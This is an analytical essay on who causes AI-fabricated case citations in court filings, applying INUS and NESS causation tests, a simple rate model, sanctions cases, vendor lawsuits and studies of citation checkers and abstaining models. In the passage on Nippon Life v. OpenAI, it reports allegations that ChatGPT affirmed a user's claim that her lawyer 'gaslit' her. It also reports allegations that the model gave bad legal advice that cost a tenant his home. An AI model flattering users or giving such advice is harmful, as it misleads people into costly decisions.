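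Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, which stands for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, $A$ is an INUS condition of a result $P$ if, for some $X$ and $Y$,

$$P \iff (A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y,$$

and neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient for $P$ alone. $X$ is whatever else has to be present for $A$ to produce the result, and $Y$ covers all the other ways in which the result can come about.

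| | House fire | *Lexos* |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Short circuit | ChatGPT generates *Hockett* |
| $X$ | Flammable material nearby, no sprinkler | Seth uses it, nobody checks and removes it, the team files the brief |
| $Y$ | An overturned stove, among others | Somebody invents a case on purpose |
| $P$ | The house catches fire | A nonexistent case reaches the judge |

Missing verification is also an INUS condition, as we can see if we let $A$ stand for it and include the fabrication in $X$. Verification plays the same role as the sprinkler in Mackie's example, and Mackie treats the absence of a sprinkler as a condition of the fire, just like the short circuit.

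A fake case reaches a judge only if someone or something invents it and nobody removes it, so fabrication is as necessary as missing verification. One could object that missing verification is more fundamental because people can invent cases without ChatGPT, but this compares a general factor with a specific one. ChatGPT is one possible source of fake cases, just as Seth was one of five people who could have checked.

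Mackie was unsure how to treat the two bullets, and thought that our ordinary idea of a cause does not settle such cases. In 1985, the law professor Richard Wright dealt with them by defining a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). He built on Mackie and on a nearly identical test by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

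Under the NESS test, *Hockett* is a cause of the false citation reaching the judge, whatever else was wrong with the brief. The invented case in the draft, the fact that nobody removed it, and the filing are together sufficient to put a false citation before the judge, and without *Hockett* the other two are not. The misattributed passage is also a cause, because it belongs to a sufficient set of its own. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe the but-for test as a corollary of this broader test that works only when there are no surplus causes.

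The NESS test has no degrees. The invention, the missing check and the filing all pass it, and none passes by more than another.

### Why removal cannot rank the causes

The same is true of rates. Let $p$ be the share of AI-assisted drafts that contain a fabricated citation, and let $q$ be the share of those drafts that go to court without anyone verifying and removing it. (They are the factors $h$ and $u$ in the chain from a filing to a database entry.) The share of drafts that end in an incident is

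$$r = p \times q .$$

Purely as an illustration, take $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$. Of 1,000 drafts, 200 contain a fake. Lawyers catch the fakes in 190 of them and file the other 10, so the rate is 1%.

| | $p$ | $q$ | Incidents per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Half as many drafts contain a fake | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Lawyers miss half as many | 0.2 | 0.025 | 5 |
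| Both | 0.1 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| No draft contains a fake | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lawyers catch every fake | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Halving either number halves the incidents, and setting either to zero prevents all ten. If we measure each cause by the share of incidents that would disappear without it, the model and missing verification each account for 100%. Because these shares add up to 200%, we can't use them to decide which cause is bigger, just as we can't say whether length or width contributes more to a field's area.

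Any ranking of the two causes by percentage points depends on their starting values. Cutting $q$ from 5% to zero prevents all ten incidents, while cutting $p$ from 20% to 15% prevents only two or three, because five points is all of $q$ but only a quarter of $p$.

In this model, a more careful firm can also be more likely to appear in Charlotin's database, because it files more drafts. Suppose a large firm misses only 1% of the fakes, so that its incident rate is 0.2% per draft. If it files 500 AI-assisted drafts a year and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one incident. A solo practitioner who misses 5% but files only ten such drafts has a chance of about 10%.

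### One question about history and another about firms

Mackie pointed out that a question such as "What causes influenza?" is incomplete. It can mean "Why do some people get influenza while others don't?", and the virus is a good answer to that. It can also mean "Why do only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill?" The virus can't be the answer to that question, because everyone in the comparison was exposed to it. Mackie called the range of cases under comparison the causal field.

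The question "What causes fabricated citations?" is incomplete in the same way. If someone wants to know why they became common after 2022, the causal field is the legal profession before and after chatbots, and the answer is mostly the rise in $p$, measured as a share of all drafts and not just AI-assisted ones. Suppose one draft in 100,000 contained an invented case before 2022, and lawyers now use AI for a tenth of their drafts, a fifth of which contain an invented case. Then $p$ has risen from 0.00001 to 0.02, or 2,000-fold. If $q$ started at 0.05, it could have risen at most 20-fold, because it can't exceed 1.

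Chatbots probably raised $q$ somewhat too, because they separated finding a citation from reading the case.

Someone else may want to know why one firm filed a fake citation when another firm with the same software did not. The causal field is now the firms that use that software. These firms have much the same $p$, so the difference comes mostly from $q$. If one firm misses 1% of its fakes and another misses 20%, the second will file 20 times as many fakes per draft, although the model is equally a necessary cause at both.

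That answer holds only if the firms use similar models for similar work. A firm with a poor tool and unusual arguments can have more incidents than a less careful competitor. A firm also chooses its tools, so it is partly responsible even for $p$.

Much of the disagreement about the cause comes from people answering different questions. Liu and colleagues, who call the problem systemic, are explaining a change over time. A judge who asks why a particular lawyer filed *Hockett* is comparing that lawyer with others who had the same software and the same duty.

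### When better models mean less checking

Halving $p$ halves the incidents only if $q$ stays the same, and it may not. The law professor Eliza Mik argues in *Caveat Lector* (2024) that the fluency and superficial plausibility of AI-written text discourage people from verifying it. She adds that less competent users detect fewer of the errors. Her argument concerns early models and she ran no experiments herself, but the automation bias experiments with pilots' instruments and mammograms are consistent with it.

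Experience could have a similar effect. When $p$ is 0.2, a lawyer who checks everything finds a fake in about one draft in five and has good reason to keep checking. When $p$ is 0.02, it takes about fifty drafts to find one, and many people would have stopped looking by then. If $q$ rises from 0.05 to 0.5 as a result, the rate stays at 1% (0.2 × 0.05 before, 0.02 × 0.5 after), even though $p$ has fallen tenfold.

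This effect is limited because $q$ can't exceed 1, so the rate of incidents can't exceed $p$. Once fewer than 1% of drafts contain a fake, the rate must fall below the original 1%, even if nobody checks anything.

The values of $p$ and $q$ may also be correlated across lawyers, perhaps because people who choose a tool carelessly also check its output carelessly. Suppose half of all lawyers have $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.09$, and the other half have $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.05, but the overall rate is 1.4% instead of 1%, and the first group produces 27 of every 28 incidents.

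### How people choose "the" cause

People rarely list every necessary factor when they explain an event. They say a cigarette caused the fire and leave out the oxygen. Wright and Puppe recount that Arthur Schopenhauer regarded the entire set of conditions as the cause, and observed that people often use the word "cause" for the last change that completes the set. In *Lexos* the last change was the filing, which points to the lawyers as the cause.

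In *Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré explained that people pick out as the cause whatever departs from the normal course of things. People attribute a house fire to the burning cigarette on the carpet rather than to the oxygen, which is normally there. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued that "normal" here covers rules as well as frequencies. They discuss an experiment in which administrative assistants may take pens from a receptionist's desk but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist runs out. Most people said that the professor caused the problem, though it would not have happened unless both had taken a pen.

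By this standard, what counts as "the" cause of fabricated citations can change even if they keep reaching court in the same way. In 2023 Judge Castel called invented cases "unprecedented", and they were the abnormal factor. By 2026 all lawyers were supposed to know that chatbots invent cases, so failing to check citations seems more abnormal than it did. Frequency and rules can also give different answers about what is normal. If lawyers often sign papers without much thought, as Richmond observed, then signing an unread brief is common but still breaks a rule.

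Another way to choose is to ask who could most easily have prevented the harm. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists. OpenAI can't read each brief before a lawyer files it, but an improvement to ChatGPT reaches thousands of firms at once. Companies that sell research tools could program them to check every citation before displaying it, so the answer depends on which product the lawyer used.

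Duty also affects which cause we single out. If a gardener lets the flowers die, we say the gardener's neglect killed them, although the neighbours could have watered them. For the same reason, judges single out the lawyer who signs the filing. Some courts leave this choice to common sense. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, Chief Justice Mason preferred a "common sense" approach over the but-for test in a case about a truck driver's liability.

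One can legitimately call the lawyer "the cause" because the lawyer had a duty, but it would then be circular to argue that the lawyer deserves the blame for being "the cause".

### Keeping blame separate

To avoid this confusion, Wright and Puppe want lawyers to use causal language only for how something came about, and to argue about responsibility separately. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of American law influence courts, mixed the two for 75 years under phrases such as "legal causation". Its latest summary of the law on physical and emotional harm uses "factual causation" for how the harm came about and "scope of liability" for how far a defendant should answer for it.

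The fines in *Lexos* show why the distinction is useful. Any one of the five lawyers could have stopped *Hockett*, so all five failures were necessary. Yet the judge fined Seth $5,000, fined three of the others less, and did not fine the fifth. The judge was grading fault, since causation alone could not have produced those differences.

Blaming the lawyer doesn't clear the developer. If fabrication and missing verification each account for all of the incidents, attributing them to the lawyer's failure to verify doesn't reduce the number attributable to the model's fabrication.

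### The lawyer's duty

Courts and bar associations hold lawyers responsible for checking what they file. The Sixth Circuit wrote in *Whiting* that no court filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified. The American Bar Association's first formal opinion on lawyers' use of AI, Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, also requires human oversight and fact-checking, Straight Arrow News reports. George Cardona, chief trial counsel of the State Bar of California, told the same outlet that lawyers remain responsible for their work whether or not they use technology.

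This rule makes sense even if models are the main reason for the rise since 2022, because the client hired the lawyer, the judge relies on the lawyer's signature, and checking citations takes little effort. It does not cover what the software company owes the lawyer.

### Criticism of the vendors

Pfefferkorn writes that "the buck stops with the attorney", but also that companies, especially those that make legal research tools, must not oversell their products or hide the shortcomings. In her words, "their marketing shouldn't outgun their disclaimers". In many of the cases she read, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can give wrong results.

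*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) objects to the outcome of *Farris*, the CoCounsel case. The court punished the lawyer, but no proceeding named Thomson Reuters, which had advertised the product as reliable. The paper proposes an "Architectural Defect Doctrine" that would apply product liability to companies that sell legal AI.

The asymmetry is real, but the Sixth Circuit could hardly have corrected it, because it was hearing an appeal against a prison sentence and Thomson Reuters was not a party. If the lawyer sued the company, he could demand the software's logs, which would be better evidence than his own account.

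### What a product liability claim would have to show

The arguments may resemble those in product liability suits over other harms. McGuireWoods (2025) describes suits over self-harm in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o defectively, because the model fell short of what consumers expect and safer designs were feasible. They also allege that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that a proper warning would have made users more sceptical.

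For fabricated citations, the design argument looks stronger than the failure-to-warn argument. A feasible safer design exists at least for tools with a case database, which could withhold any citation not found in it. A failure-to-warn claim must separately show but-for causation, meaning that a better warning would have changed what the lawyer did. Desmarais and Wilkins both knew that chatbots invent material and still filed some. The warning argument would be more convincing for people without lawyers, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

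A developer would probably answer that the lawyer's failure to check broke the chain of causation. Wright and Puppe describe a limit on responsibility for harm that occurred only because of some other, highly unexpected cause. With more than 2,000 matters on Charlotin's list, an unchecked citation is hard to call highly unexpected.

### The suits against OpenAI

An American subsidiary of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life filed the most relevant suit, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) summarises the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT said he had. She then fired her lawyers and used the chatbot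 to produce more than 60 filings, which included a fabricated citation.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abetting an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports its argument that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that whether she made appropriate arguments is "a question of her actions". OpenAI also said that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill and can't have the intent that these claims require. Nippon replied that a company is responsible for its tool under ordinary product liability doctrine, and that OpenAI itself formed the intent by how it trained the model.

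OpenAI praises ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers and also calls it a mere predictor of words. Kalish thinks OpenAI is contradicting itself, but the two claims are compatible, since a law book is also helpful and has no intentions. ChatGPT's lack of intent doesn't show, however, that OpenAI designed it with reasonable care. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* identifies the design defect as the "absence of refusal architecture", meaning that the software was not built to decline requests for legal help.

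The suit was still pending on 9 October 2026. Even if Nippon wins, the ruling might not settle much about fabricated citations, because Nippon's main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged a hopeless lawsuit.

Two newer suits concern bad legal advice outside court. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a California business owner accused OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's reliability, after relying on defective confidentiality agreements. In early November a Danish tenant, Klaus Elmfelt, sued in San Francisco. According to Proto Thema's *ChatGPT*, he says ChatGPT assured him he could withhold rent without risking eviction, and he lost his home in June. No court has tested his allegations yet.

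No court appears to have held a developer liable for a fabricated citation. A lawyer sanctioned for filing one would have the most direct loss to claim, but none of these three plaintiffs is such a lawyer. A sanctioned lawyer would have to ask OpenAI or Thomson Reuters to pay for a penalty that the judge imposed because the lawyer had not checked the citation.

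## What happened when courts, firms and developers changed one of the causes

If fabrication and missing verification are both necessary, reducing either one should reduce the number of fake citations that reach a judge. Courts have tried to use penalties and new rules to make lawyers check more. Some firms have banned AI, and researchers have built tools that check citations or decline to give one. Each is a rough experiment on one of the causes, but the results are hard to interpret because AI use, the models and how closely opponents checked citations were also changing.

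### Larger penalties

The heaviest penalties have grown a great deal since *Mata*, though not steadily.

| Date | Case | Penalty | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm | Misleading statements to the judge |
| December 2025 | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | About $110,000 in fines and legal fees | No explanation and no remorse |
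| March 2026 | *Whiting v. City of Athens* | $15,000 per lawyer, plus the other side's fees and double costs | Earlier discipline, and defiance of the order to show cause |
| June 2026 | *Lnu v. Blanche* | $2,500 per lawyer and a six-month suspension | Repeated denials that AI was involved |

NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that in *Couvrette*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months with 15 fake cases and eight invented quotations. When the fakes were discovered, the lawyers offered only to file a list of corrections if the other side asked for sanctions. One of the clients may have helped generate the citations. The judge struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

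The lead lawyer's own fine was $15,500 for 15 fabricated citations and eight false quotations. It followed the rates the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) had applied to another lawyer, $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. Most of the remaining $95,000 or so was the other side's legal fees, so the total reflects the work the fakes caused as well as how seriously the judge took them. The judge called the case a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to the ABA Journal. The next largest American penalty that Vaquill found in Charlotin's database, $85,567.75 in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, also consists of fees.

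In *Whiting*, the court fined the two lawyers $15,000 each for all three appeals together. The other side claimed $26,315.09 in fees and no costs, so the lawyers would owe about $56,300 between them if the court approved the full claim. Mealey's *6th Circuit Sanctions Attorneys $30,000 For AI Errors In COVID-Protest Appeal* (2026) counts only the fines, while Mondaq's total of $116,315.09 includes a fine of $45,000 for each lawyer.

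Judge Bush justified the amount partly by arguing that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate", citing the continuous stream of new cases. But recorded cases can rise even when penalties work fairly well. If lawyers wrote twice as many briefs with AI and opponents noticed twice the share of fakes, recorded cases would quadruple if lawyers checked no more than before. They would still double if lawyers let through half as many fakes per brief.

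Any deterrent effect would also be delayed, because a penalty can deter only later filings and courts issue decisions months after the briefs. The Sixth Circuit's judges had reviewed briefs in *Whiting* by August 2025, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument in *Lnu* that October, so neither pair of lawyers could have learned from *Couvrette* before filing. A fair test of the larger penalties would look at briefs written in 2026. Charlotin's list has grown more steadily since the start of that year, which could be an early sign of deterrence or may just reflect a limit on how many cases he can add.

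Fines deter less than their size suggests, because few people expect to pay them. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking a brief costs a lawyer $600 in time, that the draft has a 20% chance of containing a fabricated citation, and that a fabricated citation has a 10% chance of leading to a fine. Skipping the check then costs 2% of the fine on average, which is $100 for a $5,000 fine and $2,200 for a $110,000 fine. Only the larger fine makes checking worthwhile. Raising the chance of a fine from 10% to 70% would make checking worthwhile even at $5,000, because the average cost of skipping it would rise to $700.

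A lawyer who believes a colleague has already checked the citations sees almost no chance that one is fake, so no plausible fine would persuade that lawyer to check them again. Larger penalties should therefore work better on lawyers who knowingly risk filing unchecked citations than on those who wrongly believe a colleague has checked them.

The heaviest penalties also punish what lawyers did after someone noticed the fakes. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit attributed the severity of the discipline to repeated false statements. By contrast, an Oregon firm in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* avoided sanctions after it promptly admitted to two AI-generated fakes and took remedial steps, NWSidebar reports. These cases give lawyers at least as clear a reason to admit fakes quickly as to check citations before filing.

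Oregon would be a good place to study whether fines deter fabricated citations, because its appeals court has published a set fine per error. In March 2026 the court fined William Ghiorso $10,000 for a brief with 15 invented cases, down from a possible $16,500 because he was seriously ill, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports that the state's highest court ruled on AI fabrications for the first time in June. Researchers could take random samples of Oregon briefs from before and after the appeals court published its fines, and compare them with briefs from a neighbouring state that has no set fines.

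### A ban on AI at one firm

The two lawyers in *Lnu*, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, worked for an immigration firm whose rules addressed both causes. The firm had prohibited generative AI, and it told the unlicensed law graduates who wrote its legal arguments to check all their citations. The lawyers who reviewed the briefs did not normally check the citations again.

Sethi's opening brief in an asylum appeal nevertheless cited *Eduardo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder*, neither of which exists. The government's lawyers did not mention this in their answer. Rounds discovered the problem while preparing for oral argument, and Sethi then told the court that the names were "typographical errors" for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Those cases are real, but neither supports the claims about evidence that the brief had attributed to the fake ones. At the hearing, Rounds denied several times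 that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Both men later accepted that it was probable.

The writers apparently went on using AI, so this case doesn't show what happens when a firm stops using it. The firm had relied on their word that they were following the ban and doing the checking. Souster's ban in Alberta failed for a similar reason when he hired an outside contractor.

*Eduardo v. Garland* also appeared, with the same volume and page number, in a brief that Sethi had filed in another case. It is at least as likely that someone copied the citation as that a model generated it twice, since the lawyers first explained the errors by saying that someone had copied from an earlier brief. If the citation was copied, one hallucination can spread through a firm's old documents, and a better model would not remove it.

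The firm has since hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief the graduates write. Counting the errors in its briefs before and after that change would test the effect of verification much more directly than the ban tested the effect of AI use. However, the suspensions will also have changed how the firm works.

### Rules that require lawyers to verify

Texas and California have gone furthest towards writing the duty to verify into rules of their own. Demir gives their status in October 2026.

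| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California Rule of Court 10.430 | Courts must adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinations | In force since September 2025 |
| State Bar of California proposal | Lawyers must verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Comment period ended in August 2026, not yet adopted |
| Supreme Court of Texas proposal | Signers state that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval in June 2026 |

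The two proposals can't yet explain any change in the number of fabricated citations. The California rule already in force covers courts' own use of AI, so at most it would reduce errors in rulings.

Other courts have decided that they don't need special rules. The Fifth Circuit declined to adopt one and has still sanctioned lawyers for fake citations. According to an official note, the Ninth Circuit's rules "do not directly regulate the process" by which a lawyer produces a filing. The judges in *Lnu* relied on this note to hold that the violation occurs when a lawyer signs and files, whoever or whatever wrote the text.

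These courts have a point, because Rule 11 already makes a lawyer's signature a certificate, and lawyers still sign filings with fake citations. A second certificate may get no more attention than the first. But a specific statement such as "I have opened every case cited here" is harder to sign without checking than a general one. It might prompt local counsel and supervising partners to check citations they would otherwise assume somebody else had checked. One federal judge has required a specific statement from a lawyer who, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026), had put "blind trust" in her software. The judge fined her $3,000 and ordered her to certify in every later filing in the case that she had independently verified the citations.

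If states adopt such rules at different times, researchers can compare courts that have adopted them with courts that have not. They would need to audit filings rather than count published decisions, because a new rule gives judges a clear violation to write about. The number of decisions could therefore rise even while the number of fabricated citations falls.

### Software that checks citations

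Automated checking should reduce the share of fakes that lawyers miss without changing how many the models write. Liu and colleagues built the most detailed test of it, a set of 1,300 short passages. The set contains 1,000 excerpts from old appeal briefs and 300 case descriptions written by language models, most of them wrong. The researchers scored the checking systems on 390 of the passages, measuring recall (the share of errors that a system found) and precision (the share of its flags that were right).

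| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also had search tools. It raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5 but missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 is probably the better choice for a lawyer's last check before filing, because a missed fake can end a career, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check.

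With search, GPT-5 found every nonexistent case and every case name paired with another case's citation. It also found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page references. The perfect score on nonexistent cases somewhat overstates its ability, because the researchers cited those cases to series of law reports that don't exist, whereas the fabricated *Varghese* citation used a real series, volume and page.

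Some misses had little to do with law. Of the GPT-5 misses that the researchers analysed, 37% occurred because the model reached its 30-step limit before checking the citation. It often wasted steps by repeating a search that had already failed. In another 31%, it stopped early, overlooked part of a citation or returned its answer in the wrong format. These problems would probably be worse on whole briefs, because the passages had a median of two citations each, while the longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000.

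Many false alarms come from gaps in CourtListener, the database the agents searched. It lacked about 10% of the citations in the original briefs, mostly ones with Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The scored passages contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 66% of them fake, and GPT-5 labeled 25% fake. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations it did not label fake through other searches, for instance by finding a later opinion that cited the same case. Page numbers are a separate problem because they often come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

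In a brief with 60 citations, as in *Flycatcher*, about six genuine ones would be missing from CourtListener. At the rates in the test, Gemini would wrongly call four of these fake, and GPT-5 one or two. A lawyer with Westlaw can correct these errors in minutes. Someone without a subscription may have no way to tell which flagged citations are genuine, and may delete good authority.

The benefit also depends on whether lawyers use the software in addition to their own reading or instead of it. Suppose lawyers miss 5% of the fakes in their drafts. If they add an agent that misses 15.6%, and the two make independent errors, only 0.8% get through. If they stop reading and rely on the agent alone, 15.6% get through, about three times as many as before. Liu and colleagues tested the software on its own, so their results don't show which would happen in a law firm.

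### Tools that decline to give a case

Developers can also address the other cause by making models abstain more readily. ChatGPT's history is a poor test of whether this helps, because AI use and detection kept growing while the chatbot's fabrication rate fell and then rose.

Demir's experiment allows better comparisons because it holds the legal question fixed. It tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, picked the fewest wrong holdings when no correct one was available (30%, against 38% to 86% for the text-generating models), but it also rejected many correct ones. The other three picked wrong holdings more often than the best text-generating model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the format alone doesn't ensure fewer wrong picks.

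Demir then left Gemini unchanged but had the system accept its answer only if one of the decision models, Perplexity's pplx-decider, had chosen the same option. Otherwise, the system sent the passage to a person.

| Outcome | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong holding | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The gate halved the wrong citations and added about 1% to computing costs, but a person had to review four times as many passages that did have a correct holding. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a wasted review. If they are equally bad, Gemini alone scores 21.4 points of harm per 100 passages and the gated version scores 22.1. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, which is surely too low a ratio for a lawyer, Gemini alone scores 95 and the gated version about 60.

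In another part of the study, Demir trained copies of the same small model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 passages. The copy that learned from correct answers picked a wrong holding in 38% of the passages without a correct one and needlessly abstained in 7% of the others. The copy that learned to match Jev's probabilities picked a wrong holding in 31% and needlessly abstained in 25%. Only the training target differed, so this is direct evidence that training affects how readily a model declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues had argued for such an effect by reasoning about incentives. But Demir trained each copy only once, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from drafting a brief.

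A lawyer may also keep looking for cases after a tool abstains. ChatGPT's first reply to Schwartz contained no cases, and he kept asking until it gave him some. Abstention will prevent fewer fabricated citations if users switch to a tool that abstains less often.

### Results that would separate the two accounts

Both causes are necessary, so no result could show that only one of them matters. The open question is whether the number of fake citations in court varies between firms, or from year to year, mainly because of how often the software invents cases (the model-led account) or how many of those inventions lawyers let through (the verification-led account).

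| Observation | Expected if models matter most | Expected if verification matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model that fabricates half as often | Filed fakes roughly halve among its users | Filed fakes fall much less, because users check less |
| A court requires lawyers to attach a copy of every case, and the software stays the same | Filed fakes fall only a little | Filed fakes nearly disappear |
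| Two firms use the same model for similar work | Similar rates of filed fakes | Very different rates |
| One firm uses several models under the same checking procedure | Rates follow the models | Rates stay close together |

The second row is the hardest to explain if the model is the main cause, because a lawyer can't attach a copy of a case that doesn't exist. *Mata* suggests one exception, since the lawyers attached copies that ChatGPT had written. Requiring copies from Westlaw or another recognised database would prevent this, though it would burden people without a subscription.

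The first row could be tested without waiting for a new model. Researchers could give lawyers a series of AI drafts to prepare for filing, with a fake citation planted in one draft in five for half of the lawyers and in one draft in fifty for the rest. The share of fakes each group missed would measure verification directly. If the second group missed ten times the share that the first group did, a tenfold improvement in the model would not reduce the number of fakes that reach the court. If both groups missed the same share, that number would fall tenfold.
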